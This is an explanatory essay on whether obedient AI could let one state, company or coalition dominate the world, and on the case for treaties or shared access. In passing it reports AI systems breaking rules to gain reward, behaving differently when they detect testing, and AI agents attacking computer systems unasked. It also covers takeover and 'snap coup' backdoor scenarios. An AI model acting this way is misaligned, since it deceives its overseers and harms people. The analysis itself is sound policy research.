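# Obedient AI and the risk of one state achieving decisive strategic advantage

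## What decisive strategic advantage and obedient AI mean

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. Writers on international security now use it to ask what would happen if one country had such machines before the rest. Much of the debate about advanced AI concerns the danger that it escapes human control. Obedient AI, which does whatever its owner wants, poses a different danger because it might let a government do without soldiers, workers or allies, and so overpower its rivals. People who want treaties to limit AI, or arrangements to share it, often appeal to the fear of runaway machines, but the balance of power between states may be another reason for such agreements.

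### What counts as dominating the world

Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) by the research organisation Forethought. A state could have this ability without using it. If it did use it, the result might be what Bostrom calls a "singleton". Katja Grace explains this term in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of his chapter for an online reading group, as one global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

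Whether a technology gives a state a decisive strategic advantage depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. The same entry distinguishes the power to dominate from the mere power to destroy, and the second seems to fall well short of the first. In the discussion attached to Grace's summary, one reader proposed that the United States may have held a decisive advantage just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. This can't be tested, but the reply is persuasive, and a monopoly on the most destructive weapon in existence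 probably did not give the United States a decisive advantage.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds the requirement that the advantage must last. The holder must be able to secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. A state that could win a war this year but expects its rival to catch up in three years would not qualify. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that any state will ever meet this definition.

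Hegemony, the dominance of one state over the rest, comes in stronger and weaker forms that are easy to confuse. Suppose Ardia and Belmark are nuclear-armed rivals, and Ardia's AI is a year ahead of Belmark's. A year is a reasonable guess, since in Grace's summary, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers in some historical cases. What could Ardia do with its lead?

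At the extreme, Ardia could conquer Belmark by disabling its forces and installing a government of Ardia's choosing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk. The obvious obstacle is Belmark's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) credits the fear of such retaliation with limiting conflict between great powers since the late 1950s. Ardia would only have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level its leaders could accept, not make retaliation impossible, but Patell and Guest regard that reduction as technically very demanding.

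Coercion requires less of Ardia. Ardia leaves Belmark's government in place and dictates the decisions that matter, perhaps starting with an order to shut down Belmark's AI programme. Amadori and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage might stop every other AI programme through threats alone, and that doing so would make its position permanent. Many states have bullied one neighbour over one issue, but coercion counts as world domination only if it works on every rival and on almost any question.

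Ardia might also simply outgrow other countries. Forethought considers a country whose economy expands to more than 99% of global output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, and treats this as a route to a decisive strategic advantage. It is less clear that such wealth would amount to domination. Ardia could outbid, outbuild and embargo Belmark, but Belmark would still have its missiles and could refuse an order. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence does much to stop states with far better technology from dictating political terms to those that lag behind. Economic weight is best understood as a looser kind of hegemony, which becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if a state can turn it into the power to conquer or coerce.

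### What a year's lead is worth

Ardia's lead could be in any of several things. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. If Ardia has AGI and Belmark will have it in twelve months, the value of that lead depends mostly on how fast AI is advancing.

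Progress could be very fast in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the research that improves AI. Skilled researchers are scarce and take decades to raise and train. Once software can do their work, a developer can run as many copies as its computers allow. The copies design a better system, which then does better research, and the cycle repeats, perhaps extending to the design and manufacture of chips. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade. At that pace, Belmark's one-year lag would equal about ten years of progress at the ordinary rate, and its forces might look a decade out of date. Bostrom made a similar point about the AI itself. In Grace's summary, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.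 Sceptics answer that even the best inventions must pass through procurement, production and training before they change anything, and nobody has yet shown how much of that delay AI could remove.

Technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others through trade, copying, hiring or theft, would tend to narrow Ardia's lead. Forethought's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. It adds that even an announcement can help rivals, as when OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier for others to build by publishing a graph of how o1's performance rose with the computing power it used to answer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, treated diffusion as the normal case and put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI will be different. He estimated that a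 team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

That number is evidence against a small company taking over the world, but much weaker evidence against a large state doing so. The United States produces about a quarter of global output, according to Forethought, so it would only need to triple its economy to match all other countries combined if their economies didn't grow.

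### Obedience and good values

None of this helps Ardia unless its AI does what Ardia wants. Obedient AI is AI that reliably does what its controller wants, whether good or bad. The qualification matters because people use "alignment" to mean both getting AI to do what someone intends and getting AI to act well.

Suppose Ardia's president orders a superintelligent system to black out Belmark's cities in peacetime. An obedient system would comply. A system with good values would consider the people in Belmark's hospitals and might refuse. A law-following system would have to determine whether the order is legal, which could depend on whose law it follows, since Ardia's legislature may have authorised an attack that international law forbids. Law-following AI would therefore restrain a government only as far as the relevant law does, and governments write much of the law that applies to them.

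Rendall and colleagues are unconvinced by the suggestion that a superintelligence might arrive at good values by itself. That idea assumes that sufficiently intelligent creatures converge on the same moral insights, which philosophers dispute, and a machine could recognise those insights without acting on them. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They seem right about what governments will ask for, which makes obedience the more realistic assumption.

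Solved alignment here means only the assumption that developers can make even superhuman AI obedient, so that loss of control is no longer a risk. Amadori and colleagues find that the same assumption is central to the dominance doctrine, and that it is the point where the doctrine departs from the prediction that superintelligence will escape control and lead to human extinction. We assume that AI stays under control when considering what one state could do to the others.

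Current alignment methods are imperfect. Rendall and colleagues, writing in late 2026, point to AI systems that, to gain reward, knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. They also note that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

Naming "Ardia" as the controller is shorthand, since private companies build the leading systems in the United States. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Patell and Guest nonetheless focus on the government because it can buy what the companies make, it may tie them more closely to itself, and its rivals may believe that it already has. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts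 treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

The controller could also be a group smaller than the state. Forethought raises the possibility that a small group could stage a coup and have obedient AIs automate the government and much of the economy. An obedient system serves whoever can give it orders, and the state's constitution may do little to determine who that is.

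### Why other states resist the strongest

Belmark's leaders can see Ardia pulling ahead. Realism, the tradition in international relations that puts power and security first, gives a reason to expect them to resist, however friendly Ardia seems. Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect one from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who held that people without a common ruler must always be ready to meet force with force. Realists apply the same reasoning to states.

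Under anarchy, a state's safety depends heavily on how strong the others are. A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate all the others. The term also covers the policies that maintain that distribution. The basic motive, according to Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, is that states want to stay independent, because a more powerful state might oppress or even eliminate their people. When one state pulls ahead, the others can build up their own forces or ally against it. Realists call both responses balancing. Some weak states instead side with the strongest, hoping for good treatment. Balancers worry about strength even where they see no hostility, because an election or a coup can change a state's intentions, and no court will make Ardia's next government keep this one's promises.

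Precautions look like threats to other states. Hobbes observed that states enlarge their dominions "for their own security", which is unlikely to reassure their neighbours. Scholars call this the security dilemma: each side arms out of fear and so frightens the other. AI probably makes the dilemma worse because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and estimates of its abilities are often far off. Belmark's generals would have to guess what a new Ardian data centre was running.

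Realists disagree about what causes the problem. Hans Morgenthau attributed it to a human lust for power, while Kenneth Waltz saw anarchy as the essential element. If Waltz is right, Ardia cannot end Belmark's fear by choosing better leaders.

The real distribution of computing power suggests that Belmark might struggle to find enough help. Segal describes the AI world as bipolar, with the United States holding about 75% of the performance of the world's clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and China about 15%. On those figures, China and every other country together had a third of what the United States had, so the old remedy of weaker states combining to outweigh the strongest would not have worked on this measure. Computing power is not all that matters, however, and Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers.

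A state facing a rival's growing lead may be shorter of time than of allies. Realists expect other states to restore a lost balance eventually, but they admit that their theory does not let them predict when. Armies, factories and alliances take years to build, and in an intelligence explosion Belmark might have only months. On this view, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead that other states cannot balance against in time.

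States could also try to keep the balance by agreement, before any of them gets that far ahead. Binding limits are treaty obligations that restrict what AI states may build or what they may use it for. Under such a treaty, Ardia might stop short of superintelligence if Belmark did too. Shared access gives several states control over, use of, or income from the most advanced AI. Ardia might then build superintelligence, with Belmark holding a vote or a share of the proceeds.

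Realists have never ruled out such bargains. Hobbes accepted that states can sign treaties, though he expected them to interpret the terms to their own advantage. The historian E. H. Carr argued in 1939 that those who profit most from an international order can keep it only by making concessions to those who profit least. His argument is close to the case for sharing AI, though at the time it was also a case for appeasing Germany.

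## The argument that solving alignment makes one state's dominance more likely

The main argument for striking such bargains early assumes that alignment research succeeds. It runs as follows:

1. Developers learn to make even superhuman AI obedient.
2. Obedient AI gives its controller a workforce and an army that cannot refuse orders.
3. A large intelligence explosion widens the first state's lead until rivals can neither match its forces nor deter it.
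4. Nobody whose cooperation the state needs remains to restrain it.
5. World domination is therefore within the state's reach, whatever it intended at the start.
6. No court or stronger power could hold the state to a promise of restraint, so other states have reason to want limits or a share of control beforehand.

Obedience matters because rulers have always depended on people who could refuse. If Ardia's president orders an invasion of Belmark, generals can refuse, workers can strike and allies can close their bases. Machines that did all of this work would remove those chances to refuse, though whether they could do all of it depends on mines and factories as much as software. They might also cooperate better than people, as one reader argued in the discussion of *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay about whether superintelligence could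 make one company or state impossible to constrain. Large organisations usually lose efficiency as they grow because people are hard to coordinate. Copies of one AI could delegate to or trust each other, so better alignment would also make a very large organisation easier to run.

The essay itself is mostly about speed. A would-be hegemon succeeds if its power begins to sustain its own growth before threatened rivals can recognise the danger, coordinate and hit back. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all expanded quickly at first, then lost once they slowed down and their enemies had time to combine, even enemies as hostile to each other as the United States and the Soviet Union. Those coalitions had years to form, and such balancing doesn't always work. The state of Qin conquered its rivals one after another and unified China in 221 BC.

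Diplomacy would probably not speed up along with research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the problem to living through a century of technical change while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion starts.

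The case for expecting such speed is that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work AI can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two are similar in size, research as a whole should accelerate sharply. These growth rates are good evidence that research will speed up, but weaker evidence about how quickly military power will grow.

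The argument applies even when the person controlling the AI has good intentions. *Alignment is not enough*, an early essay on the subject, describes a hypothetical company head who has obedient AGI and wants to reduce suffering. The AGI develops treatments for the hundred deadliest diseases, but health systems are slow to adopt them, so the company head has it pressure a few officials. Inequality turns out to cause much of the remaining illness, so a friendlier government seems necessary. Then there is an international crisis, and the company head uses the AGI to settle it and design new global institutions. Each step looks defensible, but by the end one person has remade much of the world without asking anyone. A president with an army could do the same thing faster.

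The conclusion depends on several premises, so doubts about them compound. Assuming AI is obedient, there might be an even chance of an intelligence explosion large enough to defeat deterrence and, if that happened, an even chance that the leading state could do without everyone else's cooperation. The chance of attainable dominance would then be one in four, which is still high for an irreversible outcome. The weakest premise is probably the one about deterrence, since a rival's missiles would restrain the leading state even if it needed nothing from that rival.

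### How the first AGI project could become a world government

The most explicit version of the argument is Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, who present it as work in progress. They consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely, and think a large one could turn the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government without anyone planning it. They also list other possible outcomes, in which bottlenecks slow progress until competitors catch up, misaligned AI takes over, or governments coordinate well.

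The argument starts with the choice of what to align the AGI to, which every such project would face if alignment is achievable. The project would presumably make this choice by writing a constitution or specification of how the AGI should behave. Since no document covers every case and somebody must be able to amend it, the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say on unclear passages and changes. The board would then have ultimate control over the AGI and the later systems that the AGI helps to build.

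A company's board already has that kind of authority over its products without being considered a government, but the step from AGI to superintelligence would make that authority more significant. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that the first project to get there might soon automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It might also claim the resources of space before others could. The project could hand power back, for example by publishing the model for anyone to use, but the choice would be its own, so for a time whoever controlled the board would decide what happened to everyone else.

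They attach three conditions to this forecast. Progress has to be fast, so that the project is far ahead before others react. It has to last, because if it soon stalled, Belmark could reach the same plateau a little later. It also has to be concentrated, meaning the project can continue without relying on outsiders. If Ardia's AI needs a new generation of chips every few months, and foreign firms make the machines that produce them, those firms' governments can slow Ardia down or demand something in return.

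Hadshar and MacAskill say only that nobody can rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated, and they give no probability for all three together. The conditions also seem likely to fail together, because a project that depends on outsiders for chips will tend to be slower as well. So their note gives a reason to prepare for such an explosion, but doesn't show that it is the likely outcome.

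Hadshar and MacAskill think a private company is the least likely type of organisation to end up ruling the world, because its own government begins with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over. *Alignment is not enough* similarly expects that the American government would find a national-security reason to seize a company's AGI. A reader of the Baker-Anthropic essay disagreed, expecting that after a fast transition the developer, not its home government, would hold the power, if any human did. The government's advantage depends on acting in time, but governments have strong reasons to watch closely, so a state is a more plausible candidate for dominance than a company.

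No higher authority can take over a government's project. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain, until the leading country gave them access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Hadshar and MacAskill think such threats would be less likely to work against a consortium of governments, which would have more force and might contain the whole supply chain. They still prefer a consortium of democracies to a single state because they want to prevent autocracy. But a consortium with enough members to protect it from its worst member government would also be harder for outsiders to restrain.

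### How alignment can raise the risk of misuse

The note assumes that solving alignment puts someone in control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine that assumption in *Misalignment or misuse?* They conclude that reducing the risk of AGI takeover probably does make AGI more dangerous in human hands with many present techniques, but that it doesn't have to.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, the "alignment target". If the target is Ardia's government, Belmark's people are outside it, and their interests count only if Ardia's government cares about them. The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued earlier that aligned AGI by definition does what its operators want, so it carries the danger that they will misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that alignment doesn't have to mean serving the operators, because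 a target could include every being whose interests matter morally. Whether alignment raises the risk of misuse therefore depends on which target developers actually give the AI.

The argument also depends on whether the AI adapts when its controller's goals change. Suppose Ardia's government trains an AI on its aims in January and adopts new aims in June. A statically aligned AI still has the January aims, while a dynamically aligned one takes up the new ones. Conquering a rival involves many steps and changes of plan, so it requires something close to dynamic alignment. Obedient AI is dynamically aligned by definition. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment today's methods produce, since those methods teach models both to follow whatever instructions they receive and to hold fixed preferences.

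Their evidence is that three methods used to align models can also serve bad ends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what people prefer. Constitutional AI replaces most of the human judges with another model that applies written principles, and its developers acknowledged that it could make "pernicious systems" easier to train. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly, and the same intervention can make a model more honest or less honest.

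Companies also use alignment methods to teach models to refuse harmful requests. These refusals hinder ordinary users somewhat, although users regularly find ways around them. They would do very little to stop a state, because developers can overwrite them with a small amount of further training, and a government can order or coerce developers to do it. Misuse by a system's designers is the most straightforward case that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider, and the one that matters most for the balance of power.

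An AGI with lasting goals of its own, including resisting misuse, might be capable enough to stop a state from using it to dominate others. But few customers want an assistant that resists their instructions, and some safety research aims for "corrigible" AI, which people can correct and therefore also redirect. A defence ministry would be even less willing to accept a system that might refuse to fight.

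Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they looked at only a few techniques, mostly on older language models. Still, they make a good case that alignment supplies the control that deliberate misuse requires. They do not argue that developers should stop working on alignment. Measures such as slowing a race between developers, or requiring outside experts to assess a system before its release, could reduce the danger from both runaway AI and the people who own AI systems.

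### Comparing solved and unsolved alignment

The claim that solving alignment makes one state's dominance more likely is a comparison between two worlds where states can build superintelligence, but can make it obedient in only one. If states can't make it obedient, the state that wins the race may gain nothing, because its AI pursues its own goals and the state loses control along with everyone else. The state then can't carry out its plans, including any for conquest.

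On this comparison, the claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that dominance is likely. If the chance of one state dominating were 1% without obedient AI and 5% with it, solving alignment would make dominance five times as likely but still improbable. The chance without obedient AI is probably above zero, because alignment comes in degrees. An AI that usually followed orders might win a war for Ardia before it did something Ardia didn't want.

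The danger of losing control also discourages racing. Suppose Ardia's leaders value dominance at 100 points and losing control of their AI at minus 100. If they think the AI has a 50 percent chance of obeying them, the expected value of winning the race is zero. It rises to 80 if the chance is 90 percent, and to 100 if alignment is solved. A cautious government might therefore stay out of a race until alignment is solved. However, the danger deters only leaders who believe in it, and it is a weaker deterrent for a government that expects its rival to race anyway. Belmark gains little by holding back if Ardia's runaway AI would destroy Belmark too.

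Solving alignment would change states' incentives to agree to a treaty. When everyone expects to suffer from runaway AI, the leader and the laggards have a common reason to stop. If AI is obedient, a laggard like Belmark has more reason to want limits, because the leader, Ardia, can use what it builds, but Ardia has less reason to accept them. This is probably the best reason to negotiate while the outcomes of alignment research and the race are still uncertain.

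This argument doesn't show that solving alignment would make the world worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that humanity will either fail at alignment and permanently lose power, or succeed and use aligned AI to fix its other problems. They list "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger. A world dominated by one government may be terrible, but people would still be in charge, and some of them might be persuaded to share.

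### Who holds the view

Researchers have set out the whole argument. Governments mostly assert parts of it, and often for several reasons at once.

Chinese officials have repeatedly objected to the idea that one country, or a few, should own AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an international public good. In June 2026, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that AI should not be "owned by major countries" (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). In Shanghai that July, President Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo performance by a single country (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also asked for AI that always stays under human control, and opposed placing one country's security above that of others. Together, these last two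 demands come close to the worry about obedient AI, since a system under perfect human control can still serve one country's security at everyone else's expense.

China has also built an institution around this position. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the new body in Shanghai the day before Xi spoke. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, saw it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia and India. Chen said in PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that China would not let America have a "monopoly" of the technology.

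These statements are weak evidence that China accepts the full argument. Opposing a monopoly is easy when another country is ahead, and a government that hoped to take the lead itself might say much the same. Chinese complaints also concern trade and development. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi. The essay criticises export controls and exclusive clubs of states, but it also warns that advanced models show signs of escaping human constraint and might threaten human survival, so its argument doesn't rest on the balance of power alone.

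The numbered argument concerns dominance by one state. For middle powers such as Canada and Australia, which have some influence but far less than the United States or China, dominance by two may be nearly as bad. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a Straits Times column, Gideon Rachman describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney made the general case for resisting at Davos in January 2026. In *The Old Order is Not Coming Back* (2026), he said that great-power politics was now unconstrained, but that middle powers "aren't powerless" and could build a new order together.

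Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that as a group they can keep some real choice about technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that more of them recognise the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. Yet Britain has also joined Pax Silica, as have Japan, Australia and India. That looks more like siding with the strongest state than balancing against it, though a country can do some of both. Doing both may be getting harder. In August 2026 a report said that Washington planned to tell members of one of its AI partnerships that they could not also join duplicative initiatives. China's foreign ministry replied, in Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), that every country may choose its own partners.

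Middle powers that seek international AI rules tend to ask for safety measures. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and perhaps an international oversight body. *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, urged the United States and China to work together on AI risks. Such cooperation could make runaway AI less likely but still leave Australia dependent on two countries instead of one. Testing would also do little to prevent one state's dominance, because a perfectly obedient system might pass every safety test and still be used by its owner's army.

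### What "justifies on its own" would require

A government could support limits on AI because it fears AI escaping human control, and treat the balance of power as an extra reason. The claim that the balance of power justifies limits or sharing on its own is stronger, because it means an agreement would be worth having even if everyone knew that AI would stay obedient.

The harm would have to be serious and probable enough. Domination by one state could mean anything from permanent tyranny to heavy-handed but tolerable leadership, and people who trust the likely leader will rate the harm lower than people who don't. The probability of the harm depends on the premises about speed, deterrence and dependence. A remote chance of something irreversible can justify burdensome precautions, but not if the chance is too small, so the argument needs more than a conceivable way for Ardia to win.

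A treaty would then have to reduce that harm further than deterrence already does. States already have protection, including nuclear weapons and control over parts of the chip supply chain, and they can build up more without a rival's consent. If the chance of domination is 10% under deterrence alone and 7% with a treaty as well, the treaty reduces the risk by three percentage points. A treaty could also increase the risk if Belmark kept to the limits while Ardia cheated and pulled ahead.

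Finally, the agreement would have to do less harm than it prevents. Let *p* be the chance of domination under deterrence alone, *q* the chance with the agreement, *H* the harm of domination, and *C* the harm done by the agreement, measured in the same units. The agreement is worth having if (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *C*. With the figures above, *C* would have to be less than 3% of *H*. The agreement's harms would include delayed or lost medical and economic advances, the presence of inspectors in data centres and military sites, and the danger that a body strong enough to enforce the rules on Ardia might come to dominate everyone itself.

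## The opposing positions: a friendly coalition should lead, or global controls are the greater danger

People raise two objections to relying on a treaty to stop one state from dominating the world. The first is that if some state is going to lead whatever anyone signs, which state leads may matter more than whether there is a treaty. The second is that a treaty would need an enforcer able to stop the strongest state, and that enforcer might then dominate everyone. People who raise these objections mostly accept that superintelligence could be decisive, whereas sceptics doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage.

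### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of the argument for a friendly coalition to lead in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to leave older militaries "hopelessly outclassed", a phrase that Amadori and colleagues quote. He drew a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. It destroyed one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost about 300 people. During an intelligence explosion, he thought, a lead of a year or two might give a similar advantage. The war is a poor guide to a conflict with China because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, although Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to defeat nuclear weapons too.

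He did not assume that America would win. China could build power stations and data centres faster, and could steal the methods it lacked from poorly guarded American companies. If its government got superintelligence first, it might conquer other countries. At home, it might make the dictatorship permanent by replacing police and soldiers with obedient machines.

Aschenbrenner thought that a treaty signed during a close race would be unstable. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each would still have thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one secret project is enough to win, and each side has reason to cheat before the other does. He therefore wanted America to get clearly ahead before negotiating. Its rivals, seeing that they had lost,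 would agree not to build superintelligence, and in return America would share the peaceful benefits and leave their governments alone. Rendall and colleagues quote him as adding that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending the time on safety.

The argument that a friendly coalition should lead is easiest to accept when the only choice is which of two states leads. Suppose Ardia is a democracy, Belmark is a dictatorship, and one of them will certainly get superintelligence first. Ardia's leaders can lose an election, its judges can overrule them, and its newspapers can expose what they do. Someone in a third country who trusts neither government might still prefer that Ardia get it first.

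Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for something similar since 2024, when he proposed an "entente" of democracies. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hoped that they could turn better AI into a lasting advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. His company would gain from some of what he proposes, such as keeping advanced chips from Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

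Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) likens a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to "a war between humans and mice". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) suggests that a country only three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also argues that only comparable AI could defend a country against AI-designed drones and cyberattacks.

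Amodei wants democracies to be ahead of dictatorships, not merely level with them, because a balance of power might not protect people from their own governments. Several countries with equally good AI might deter one another while each used its AI to watch and crush its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Amodei's coalition would start with like-minded democracies. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, defend one another, and spread the medical and economic benefits of AI among themselves. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes that eventually every country would. He wants the advantages of joining and the disadvantages of staying out to grow steadily. This is a form of shared access, but the coalition sets the conditions,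 and a country that dislikes them has little bargaining power.

In January, Amodei described himself as sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons a possible exception. By September his view had shifted somewhat. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress, with companies in democracies coordinating on safety and democratic governments then seeking verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. He still wanted the United States to keep its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, supported safety coordination with China and continued export controls, but rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His new reasons for slowing down were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being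 asked to. Solving alignment would remove much of his case for slowing down but not his case for staying ahead.

In the September essay, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling. China's government called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The reaction is understandable, since a slowdown that preserves America's lead would keep China behind.

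How much America would risk by slowing down depends on the kind of lead it has. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months of research. As AI does more of the work, that computing power can run more AI researchers, more experiments, and more workers for the economy or the armed forces. America could then slow its research and still be well ahead, unless export controls failed or China pooled its chips much better than American companies did. If Parrack is right, Aschenbrenner's fear of losing by a few months is a weaker reason to race. But China would also have little reason to feel safe under an agreement that slowed research and left America's advantage in computing power intact.

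### American dominance as government policy

The United States government wants to lead, but its policy differs from both plans. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". The administration has also promised to remove regulations that it thinks would slow American companies.

In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects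 calls to work with China on AI safety*). However, Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents.

The government has not pursued dominance consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened export controls, even allowing Nvidia to ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Supporters say such sales spread American technology around the world. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

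Aschenbrenner and Amodei see winning as a step towards a settlement in which other countries get benefits in return for restraint. A government that treats winning as the goal might never offer one. The current policy therefore supports their prediction that America will try to lead, but gives much less support to their hope that it would then offer such a settlement.

### Whether the leader would stay trustworthy

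Elections and courts restrain a government only if people carry out their decisions. Suppose an Ardian court rules that the president has lost an election and must leave office. The ruling works because soldiers, police and officials will follow it. If machines that obey only the president have replaced those people, the president can ignore the ruling and stay in office. Obedient AI could therefore remove the restraints that made Ardia the better leader.

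Amodei accepts much of this. He expects that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. He also warns that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from using its forces against its own people. Some democracies, he says, are already losing those safeguards. Amadori and colleagues add the possibility of a "snap coup", in which an engineer or a foreign hacker inserts a hidden way to take control of the system. They argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence could ignore political checks and balances.

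Amodei proposes building the checks into the machines. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps with judges or a legal panel holding an off switch, and the government could not use them at home. If alignment is solved, developers should be able to make a system obey a procedure instead of a person. But a government that can order developers to retrain the system can also have the procedure removed. The safeguard would last only if no single official or branch of government could authorise the retraining, and a democracy would need to arrange that before it handed control of its army to AI.

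Even a perfect arrangement would do little for foreigners. Ardia's voters can remove a president who mistreats them, but Belmark's people have no vote in Ardia, and Ardia's courts may have no power over what its army does abroad. Britain and France ran empires while holding elections at home. If the leading state is a democracy, that is good reason to expect it to treat its own citizens decently, but less reason to expect it to share power with other countries.

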